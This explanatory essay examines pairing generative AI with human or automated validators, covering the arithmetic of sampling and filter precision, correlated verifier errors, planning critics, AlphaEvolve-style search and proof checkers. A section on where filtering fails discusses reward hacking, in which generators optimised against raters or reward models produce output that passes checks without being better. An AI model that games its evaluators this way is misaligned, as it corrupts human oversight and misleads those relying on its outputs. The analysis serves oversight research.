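# Pairing Generative AI with Human Validation, and the Case for Augmentation over Replacement

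## The proposal and its terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and a common way to use it is to let the software draft and have a person check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why some lakes are green. The chatbot writes a few paragraphs about phosphorus and nitrogen in the water, including the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A person looks up the claim and deletes the sentence if it is false. This one is true, so it stays. The sentence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, which uses it as an example of the 1,918 sentences that both people and a second AI model checked.

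The general name for this arrangement is generate-and-filter. One component proposes candidate outputs, and another accepts, rejects or corrects them. The filter can be a program, another model or a person. A person in this role is the validator, and the validation interface is everything the validator sees and has to do while checking.

The proposal's first claim is that a generator and filter together can do better than either alone. Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model drafts 100 sentences, of which 80 are true. A validator rejects 15 of the 20 false ones and, by mistake, 8 of the true ones. Of the 77 sentences left, 72 are true, which raises the share of true sentences from 80% to about 94%. Rejecting a quarter of the sentences at random would, on average, leave the share unchanged. The validator only has to reject false sentences at a higher rate than true ones,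 which does not require knowing more than the model or being able to write 100 such sentences in an afternoon. The filtering does lose eight true sentences and take up the validator's time.

Many people who make this claim also argue that research should aim at augmentation, meaning AI that raises what people can do, rather than replacement, meaning AI that does their work without them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) demands AI that collaborates with doctors, teachers, lawyers and building contractors instead of automating them out of a job. Similar preferences appear in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) as cyborgism, and in economics in Erik Brynjolfsson's warning about a "Turing Trap".

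The performance claim, about how well human-AI teams do, and the research claim, about what researchers ought to build, do not imply each other. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes an AI assistant, which supports scientific work under close human direction, from an "AI Scientist", which forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its theories with some autonomy. King grants that machines and human scientists have complementary strengths today. People are still better, for instance, at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. His goal is nonetheless to automate discovery, up to Nobel quality by 2050. The Atlantic cites a study in which, by its account, radiologists became less accurate when they used an AI diagnostic tool, although the tool performed better than two-thirds of radiologists. On its face, this is evidence against pairing doctors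 with the tool, at least in that form, but The Atlantic treats it as a case of automation overreach and so as a reason to want better collaboration.

### How a model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random in accordance with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

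p(answer | question) = p(w₁ | question) × p(w₂ | question, w₁) × p(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

Since each step involves a random draw, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Running the model several times is called sampling, and it makes many candidate answers easy to produce. If a model gives Canberra a 70% probability of being the capital of Australia and Sydney 30%, about seven of ten samples will be Canberra, and a majority vote will usually return the right city. If those probabilities are reversed, the vote will usually return Sydney, and a hundred more samples will make that more likely. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of chance but cannot correct wrong probabilities, so a check for that kind of error has to use information from outside the model.

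This kind of training favours likely text, so it favours true statements only when they are likelier than false ones. When thousands of documents repeat a fact, the likely answer is also the true one. For an obscure date or the title of a minor article, the model still assigns probabilities and the software still draws a token, so even a wrong answer has the same grammar and assured tone as a correct one. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* describes current systems as remarkably fluent but still prone to trouble in "distinguishing truth from plausible fiction". Search tools and further training reduce the problem but don't remove it. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that looked up every claim on the web, and its verdict was still wrong for about one sentence in eight.

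That fact-checker also shows how sampling can measure a model's uncertainty. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the outputs that failed an automatic format check (leaving about 33 on average), and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence. This number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers with 70% confidence should be right.

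People's judgments enter the process well before any validator sees a draft. The DeepMind study, for example, used human feedback in most of the ways that developers do. Raters wrote demonstrations, working through sentences step by step as the model was meant to, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The same raters compared pairs of outputs and marked which was better. The researchers used these preferences to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which output people would prefer, and used it to choose which of the surviving outputs to show. Finally, a separate group of trained raters labelled the test sentences, three people to a sentence, and the majority label became the standard of correctness. The fact-checking model's accuracy score of 87.7% therefore means that it agreed with careful human fact-checkers 87.7% of the time.

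If developers train a model on what people approve of, and people cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards answers for looking sound. Amplified oversight (also called scalable oversight) is an attempt to avoid this problem by using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone. It is the main reason AI safety researchers, and not only designers of office software, care whether a person and a model can check better together.

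### Two yardsticks

"Better together" is ambiguous unless the comparison is specified. If a person scores 70 on a test alone, an AI system scores 85 alone, and the person scores 80 with the system's help, the pairing does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone.

Against the person alone, yes: the gain over the unaided human is 80 − 70 = 10 points. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "human augmentation", a narrower sense of the word than the research aim described above. Against the better of the two members, no: 80 − 85 = −5. The team would have synergy only if it scored above 85, and as things stand the best policy, going by the score alone, is to send the person home. Many papers call synergy complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI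 Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors, or losses L, on a given set of cases:

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

If loss is simply points missed, the example gives 20 < min{30, 15}, which is false.

The same thing happened in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues recount. It used the same design, interface and pool of participants for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, and the AI system was equally accurate in each.

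| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Gain over the unaided human | Margin over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The hotel-review team shows the larger gain over the unaided human, but it is the one that lacks synergy. An experimenter who had not measured the AI system alone would have reported it as the greater success. That omission is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI. Only 171 included a score for the AI alone, and among those the average team did worse than its better member alone.

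The right measure depends on the alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, the AI cannot be used alone, so the relevant measure is the gain over the unaided human. Where either could do the job, people who praise teamwork usually mean synergy, whether or not they have measured it. The question came up long before chatbots, in centaur chess, where a person and a chess program play as one side.

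Synergy is a demanding test, but it leaves out a good deal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative, so a poor judge and a poor model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Measuring it also requires the correct answers, so it can only be established afterwards, not when someone is deciding whom to trust in a particular case. Nor does it account for the work required. A team that scores 86 where the AI alone scores 85 has synergy even if the extra point took a specialist all week.

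### Three roles for the person

So far the person has done only one job, selecting among outputs. The validator accepts or rejects what the model produced, or picks the best of several candidates. The work grows with the number of candidates, and the validator can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output when one would have done better unaided, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all output will tend to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

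Confidence-based routing, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, instead accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and has a person decide the rest. This saves a great deal of human attention, but it depends much more on calibration than selecting does, because nobody checks the AI's confident errors.

The remaining role is steering the generation, in which the person shapes the output as the model produces it by rewording the request, cutting off an unpromising line, or rewriting a paragraph and having the model continue from the new version. Steering is hard to assess with either yardstick. The finished text is a joint product, and it is often unclear what the model would have written alone, since without the person's interventions it would have been answering a different request. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their analysis, which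 leaves out tasks that a person or an AI system can manage only with the other's help.

The roles can overlap, and a person who decides the uncertain cases may well have an AI assistant to help. But researchers have tested some roles far more than others. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to selecting. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Most results about "human-AI teams" therefore come from people accepting or overruling a suggestion.

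### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of a working partnership with computers predates any machine capable of it. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from biology, citing the fig tree, which depends on one insect for pollination and feeds that insect's larva. As part of his evidence, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, recorded his own working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He proposed that machines could take over that work, while people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, judge what the equipment contributed and step in when something very improbable happened. This division of work includes, in outline, all three of the roles above.

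Licklider also distinguished symbiotic systems from some systems of his day that he called "semi-automatic." These had started out as attempts at full automation, and their operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. A person who is routed only the cases that a model cannot handle may be closer to those operators than to the partner Licklider had in mind.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report written at the research institute SRI for the US Air Force, gave the programme its name. Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His best-known illustration is an architect working at a display screen with a computer "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, looks at the result and changes it. The clerk redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto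 the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart insisted on improving the whole system of a trained person with language, methods and machines, because a change in one part could help only if the others changed with it.

In the architect's office, though, the person drafts and the machine checks. Licklider's division of labour is similar, with people proposing hypotheses and computers testing them against data. Generate-and-filter reverses this, giving the machine much of the formulating that both men reserved for people. They also set the milder standard of success. Licklider expected the partnership to outperform "man alone", and Engelbart compared his system with "an unaided human". In 1960 there was little reason to ask for more, since no computer could do an architect's or a scientist's work by itself. But Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking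 in the distant future, and he defended symbiosis as the best use of the interim, which he guessed might last 10 years or 500.

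## Generating many candidates and filtering them

In the example of the 100 drafted sentences, 80 were true before anyone checked them. A filter has to reject more when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model solves one in five problems of a certain kind, and a person working alone solves half. The model can still help this person, because it can make ten attempts in a minute and the person may recognise a right answer that they would never have found.

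### From candidates to solved problems

Let p be the probability that one attempt is right, here 0.2. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call this coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had a model try to fix real bugs from public software projects, and the share of bugs with at least one attempt that passed the project's tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

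Coverage only tells us that a right answer is somewhere in the pile, and somebody still has to pick it out. Let the filter accept a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. A candidate is then both right and accepted with probability ps, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are right, which is the filter's precision, is therefore

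ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Although the filter judges nine candidates in ten correctly, it still lets many wrong answers through because they outnumber right ones four to one.

Sometimes the filter accepts nothing at all. It accepts any given candidate with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so it rejects all ten with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If the person submits one of the accepted candidates at random, the probability of ending up with a right answer is 0.69 × 0.95, or about 66%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula, which is precision multiplied by the chance that the filter accepts anything:

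P(solved) = [ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)] × [1 − (1 − ps − (1 − p)f)ⁿ]

So the pair solves 66% of the problems, compared with 20% for the generator alone and 50% for the person alone, which is synergy in the strict sense. But on about 29% of problems, the person approves a wrong answer and the pair submits it.

| Candidates | At least one is right | Solved with one filter | Solved with two independent filters |
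|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 93% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 95% |

With a single candidate, the filter does harm because it occasionally rejects a right answer and leaves no alternative. With one filter, sampling more than about 20 candidates achieves almost nothing because the success rate has reached the filter's precision, and only a better filter can raise it further. Brown and colleagues found a similar limit on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of their best automatic method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

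By the same formula, a checker can beat a person who solves half the problems alone only if precision exceeds 50%, which means that ps must be larger than (1 − p)f. With p = 0.2, the checker must be more than four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will solve at most 43% of the problems, however many candidates they read. If they can solve half the problems alone, they would do better without the model.

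These results assume that every problem is equally hard, and they depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose the model's 20% is an average. On half of the problems 40% of its attempts are right, and on the other half none are. Ten attempts now include a right answer for only about 50% of the problems. When all ten are wrong, a filter with f = 0.1 still accepts at least one of them 65% of the time. The pair now solves 43% of the problems, less than the person alone, although the generator's average and the filter are unchanged.

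Real models are closer to the second case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves MATH problems on 27% of attempts on average. By the simple formula, ten attempts should cover 96% of problems. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured success rates on individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slow growth of coverage over many samples to the same cause, a long tail of problems with tiny success rates.

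### A second filter, and why its mistakes must differ

A second filter can raise precision above 69% if it doesn't repeat all of the first filter's mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are right, and the first filter passes 180 of them along with 80 of the 800 wrong ones, precision is 69%. A second filter with the same error rates but independent errors would pass 162 of the 180 right candidates and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, raising precision to 95% (162/170). If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would pass all 260 candidates and precision would stay at 69%.

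*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the favourable case as a multiplication of odds:

odds after the filter = odds before × s/f

Here s/f is 9, so the odds that a candidate is right go from 1:4 to 9:4 after it passes one filter and 81:4 after it passes two. The rule requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is right or wrong, knowing one filter's verdict must not help us predict the other's. Two filters can and should agree on most answers, but they must not accept the same wrong ones more often than chance would predict.

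Most pairs of filters fall between independence and duplication. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half the initial answers are right, and each filter passes all the right answers and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. If the filters are independent, about 0.2% of the answers that survive five checks are wrong. If the verdicts of any two filters on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The first filter removes the wrong answers that are easy to catch, so the wrong answers that reach later filters are mainly the ones that are hard to catch.

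The problem is worse if some wrong answers pass every filter of a given kind. Suppose 5% of the wrong answers in the running example do. Even if the filters accepted every right answer and rejected every other wrong one, precision could not exceed 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. Real filters also reject some right answers, so a long series of checks can lower precision. Han gives a case in which the average filter is 2.2 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, yet precision eventually falls towards zero as the number of filters grows. This happens because the filters eventually remove right answers at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones.

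Language models make very similar mistakes in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that errors become more alike as models become more accurate.

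It is less clear whether buying the second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports higher correlations between models from the same developer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models judging other models' outputs, reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Even using a different type of judge may not be enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judging model of another type.

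This gives a reason for using a person as the filter even if the person is no more accurate than another model. A less accurate checker can add more than a better one if fewer of its errors overlap with the generator's. But this assumes that people and models make different mistakes. Models learned from text that people wrote, and a validator who also believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pass the model's mistake.

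### When filtering stops working

The scheme depends on checking being easier than producing, as it is for many tasks. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if they could not have found the factors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that checking is not always easier. Some false claims break a rule of arithmetic or contradict the source they cite, but detecting others takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer. A checker without that expertise accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates, so s is close to f in the formula. If they accept 60% of each, precision equals p, and the check has not raised the share of right answers.

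Sampling can also fail by returning the same error repeatedly. Ten copies of one wrong answer give no more coverage than a single attempt, and a validator who sees all ten may mistake the repetition for corroboration. The usual remedy is to vary the samples by drawing less probable words. Those words are also more often wrong, so variety tends to lower p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, while raising the value of each further attempt.

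The most serious failure arises because f depends on the wrong answers as well as the filter. The arithmetic so far has treated it as a fixed property of the filter. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good check must be sound, easy to run and robust against a generator trained to pass it, and that only formal domains such as proofs, running code and games have such checks. It argues that human raters, reward models and model judges all fail under enough optimisation. It cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a system optimised its outputs against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while a separate measure of real quality peaked and then fell.

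This can happen without anyone intending it. Iyengar finds, on three sets of programming problems, that the wrong programs of more capable models pass an imperfect check more often. In the running example, if a new model doubles p to 0.4 but its wrong answers are plausible enough to triple f to 0.3, precision is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 67%. The generator is right twice as often, but the accepted answers are slightly less reliable than before. A validator's measured error rates therefore hold only for the model whose answers it was checking when they were measured.

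### People filtering generated text

Researchers first tried this arrangement with human judges when producing text to train and test other models. Companies had been paying crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for a fee) to write these examples, which were often repetitive or careless. From about 2021, several groups had a model write the examples and asked people to judge them.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, a question, its correct answer and some example explanations they had written, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct. They generated five explanations for each question, one by choosing the most probable word at every step and four by random sampling. Three crowdworkers rated each explanation, and it counted as acceptable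 only if all three approved.

On commonsense questions, the most probable explanation was acceptable 46.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was acceptable 79.5% of the time. On a second task, explaining whether one sentence implies another, the figures were 31.5% and 51.2%. The gain came only from having more candidates, since the random samples were individually much worse, at 25.1% and 11.3%. If the five attempts had been independent and every item equally hard, those rates would have given coverage of about 83% and 58%. Actual coverage fell short of the formula here too, though by much less than on MATH.

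The researchers used about 19,000 of the crowdworkers' ratings per task to train a smaller model, which then selected the final explanations. On commonsense questions, this filter picked an acceptable explanation 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% when selecting by GPT-3's own probabilities and 82.0% for a hypothetical perfect selector. On the sentence task, the three figures were 38.7%, 32.0% and 52.4%. The filter therefore achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement over GPT-3's probabilities.

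One reason for caution is that raters' approval measures whether an explanation seems good. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 explained the correct answer about equally well when it would have chosen a different one itself, so they advised against using such explanations in real systems. Another is that the raters agreed with one another only modestly. In one comparison, filtering raised how often people preferred GPT-3's explanation to a human-written one from 46% to 70%, but agreement among raters in the second round was 0.05, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

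Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built a whole dataset in this way. Its items are pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The process had four stages:

1. A program searched MultiNLI, an existing human-written dataset, for items on which a trained model had wavered, and grouped each with four similar ones.
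2. GPT-3 wrote five new items in the style of each group.
3. An automatic filter threw out obvious failures and kept the half on which the trained model's predictions had varied most.
4. Two crowdworkers reviewed each of the remaining 118,724 items. They labelled it, and could also revise or discard it.

The final dataset, WANLI, had 107,885 items. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on WANLI and another on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large, and tested both on eight other datasets. The copy trained on WANLI did better on all eight. It scored 89.3% on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, while the MultiNLI copy scored 78.1%. On a set that people had written to fool models, the scores were 41.1% for the WANLI copy and 32.4% for the MultiNLI copy.

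It is hard to tell how much credit the human reviewers deserve, because Liu and colleagues did not test the pipeline with any stage removed. Each variant would have meant paying for another large dataset. Reviewers discarded only about 9% of the items, and just 3.5% of the final set contains a revision. Their labelling seems to have mattered more. GPT-3 was meant to produce equal numbers of the three relations, but after review only 15% of the items were contradictions, so the reviewers must have overruled the intended label on many items. The researchers deliberately limited editing because, in pilot runs, annotators who revised freely often brought back the same telltale patterns that had spoiled earlier human-written datasets.

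Chung, Kamar and Amershi directly compared correcting with discarding in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023). They had a later version of GPT-3 write labelled texts for eight classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, usually 5,600 texts at a time, and then trained a small classifier on those texts. To make the texts more varied, they raised the randomness of sampling and suppressed words that GPT-3 had already used often. Both methods increased diversity but made the labels less accurate, which is the trade-off described above.

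They then tried two repairs, replacing wrong labels with right ones and removing out-of-scope texts (those that did not belong to the task or that no label fitted). When both diversity methods were used, correcting every label raised the classifier's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. The diversity methods also helped more when labels were corrected. Together they improved accuracy over plain generation by 9.4 points when the labels were left as they were, and by 17.8 points when they were corrected. These gains did not require inspecting every text. With 180 checked labels per dataset, and simple models that extended those checks to the rest, the small classifiers began to outperform GPT-3 used directly as a classifier.

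Removing out-of-scope texts had no consistent effect on accuracy. Chung and colleagues suggest that deletion may remove useful training examples, including borderline ones. Correcting a text instead keeps it in the training set, so the classifier can still learn from it.

The comparison favored correction, though. The researchers simulated human correction with the most accurate model available for each task, so 14.4 points is what a very good and tireless checker would have achieved. For the discarding test, one of the researchers marked 360 texts per task, and a simple model extended those judgments to the rest. Only four of the eight tasks had enough out-of-scope texts to study, and in three of those they made up less than 4% of the sample, so discarding them had little chance to help. The result is decent evidence that wrong labels were the larger problem in this data, but weaker evidence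 that correcting is better than discarding in general.

Later experiments found that discarding generated examples can help, although they compared it with leaving the data unchanged, not with correcting it. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), filtering raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.3% on one set of questions about images, but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on another. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a 1.9% improvement after automatic filters cut 200 examples to 68. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), 4,000 examples chosen by a model judge worked almost as well as a full set more than twice that size. The small gap suggested that the rejected examples still contained something useful, which fits Chung and colleagues' explanation.

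As automatic filters took over most of this work, people's role changed. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes people reviewing a small sample of the generated data to estimate its quality and adjust the filters. People still check every item where the stakes justify it, as with test questions. For *ProMQA* (2024), a set of 401 test examples about people carrying out step-by-step tasks, models wrote the questions and answers and people verified them. The reviewers approved most of the questions but added around 50% more answers of their own. The generated questions were generally sensible, but the generated answers left out some acceptable ones, which reviewers could not have added if they had only been able to accept or reject.

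## Programs and other models as filters

If someone can write down what makes an answer correct, a program can check thousands of candidates without taking up any more human attention. For example, a few lines of code can add up the prices in a travel plan to check whether it exceeds the budget. When nobody can write down the standard, as with whether an explanation is acceptable, the answer has to be read, and developers often give that job to another language model.

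### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out a general design for solving planning problems, which involve finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They argued that large language models (LLMs) could not plan reliably, but that training had given them enough information about almost every subject to make them good at guessing. In their design, the model generates possible plans, and separate programs called critics check whether the plans are correct.

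Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues built such a system and describe it in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400, and the prompt lists the available flights, rooms and restaurants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposes an itinerary. A format critic checks that the other programs can read it, and the remaining critics test it against rules such as the budget. They find that the plan breaks the room's minimum-stay rule and that the breakfast on the third day is not a valid choice. A controller puts both problems into a new prompt, along with the request and the failed plan, and the model tries again. The process repeats until every critic accepts a plan, or stops after ten rounds without one.

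"Hard" critics test whether a plan is correct and can veto it. "Soft" critics comment on matters such as style, and a language model can serve as one. If the hard critics are sound, meaning that they never accept a plan that breaks their rules, the system cannot return such a plan. In the previous section's terms, f is 0 and precision is 100%. But soundness does not help the system find a plan, because the critics can only pass what the model proposes.

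In early tests, a model proposed plans and VAL, a standard program, checked them against a formal description of the available actions. With up to 15 rounds of VAL's feedback, the model's accuracy reached 82% on Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% on a set of delivery problems. Its accuracy reached only about 10% on a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects. VAL worked as well as before, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan.

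Kambhampati and colleagues did not want the model to act as its own hard critic. They cite an experiment on graph colouring, where the task is to colour points so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Having it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones.

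People have two jobs in this design. An expert checks the domain model, which is the formal description of what each action requires and changes, once per domain. A language model can write the first draft. The user fills in whatever the request left out, once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the rounds of prompting in between, which would take too much of their time. A person who knows the answer may also steer the language model towards it without noticing. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious cues.

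Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of request: full itineraries (Travel Planner), routes through three to ten cities (Trip Planning), days spent meeting friends around a city (Meeting Planning), and meeting times that fit several people's calendars (Calendar Scheduling).

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
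| Travel Planner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip Planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting Planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar Scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The comparison favors the loop, which gets ten attempts to the model's one and uses critics taken from the benchmark's own grading code. Still, retrying alone does not explain the improvement. In a follow-up on Calendar Scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, telling the model only that its proposed time didn't work gave consistently lower accuracy than telling it why. Reporting just the first fault worked about as well as reporting all of them. Asking for several solutions in each round helped more than either, raising accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

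Hard problems stayed hard. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from no correct plans to six.

### Newer models can plan

Later results have weakened the claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, which the same research group published later in 2024, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. No ordinary language model had reached 5% on the disguised Blocks World. o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems in a version that used random names instead of misleading ones. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

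In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) then generated 360 much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. It sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle despite the new names, which might have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, out of 141.

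This refutes the claim that language models cannot plan, but most of the case for a critic still holds. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues knew which plans to trust because they had run every one through VAL. The conventional planners also typically took seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The newest models remain less reliable on other kinds of planning. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests planning with a very large collection of software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on it, and most other models score less than 60%. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test about topological relations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages 49.8% on the planning tasks. At the easy level it scores 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people. A sound critic also takes less computing to use when the planner is often right, because the loop needs fewer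 rounds to find a plan that passes.

### Filters that give a score

A checker can pass or fail a travel plan, but when the goal is to find the best object, such as the tightest packing or the algorithm with the fewest steps, it can return a score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. FunSearch was a response to the models' tendency to produce plausible but false statements, since measuring an object exposes any false claim to have found a better one.

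AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, uses the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the loop with a packing problem. A short program outputs positions for the centres of some circles. The user supplies a scoring program that rejects malformed answers and otherwise returns the radius those centres allow. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of the short programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, runs and scores the new versions, and repeats.

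A score is more useful here than a pass-or-fail verdict because a mediocre candidate that slightly beats its predecessors is kept, and the model can improve it in the next round instead of having to produce the final answer in one go. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good mathematical object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

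On 67 problems from the mathematical literature, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for most, improved on it for several, and fell short for others. In earlier work on matrix multiplication, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the record for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For 4×4 complex matrices, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm applied twice.

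The loop runs without people, but it did much better when an expert had set it up. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry, and it found only fairly large ones. When they ran it again and mentioned that a certain smaller size was possible, without saying how, it immediately came close to that size and eventually reached it. They think the system is best at finding things that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

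### Proof checkers

A high score shows that a construction works in the cases that the scoring program tried. Showing that it works in every case takes a proof, which a program can also check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The check requires no judgement, and nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. Repeating the check takes almost no effort, less than any other reliable filter in this section. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by a reliable verifier as strong grounds for a claim in the formal fields that have one.

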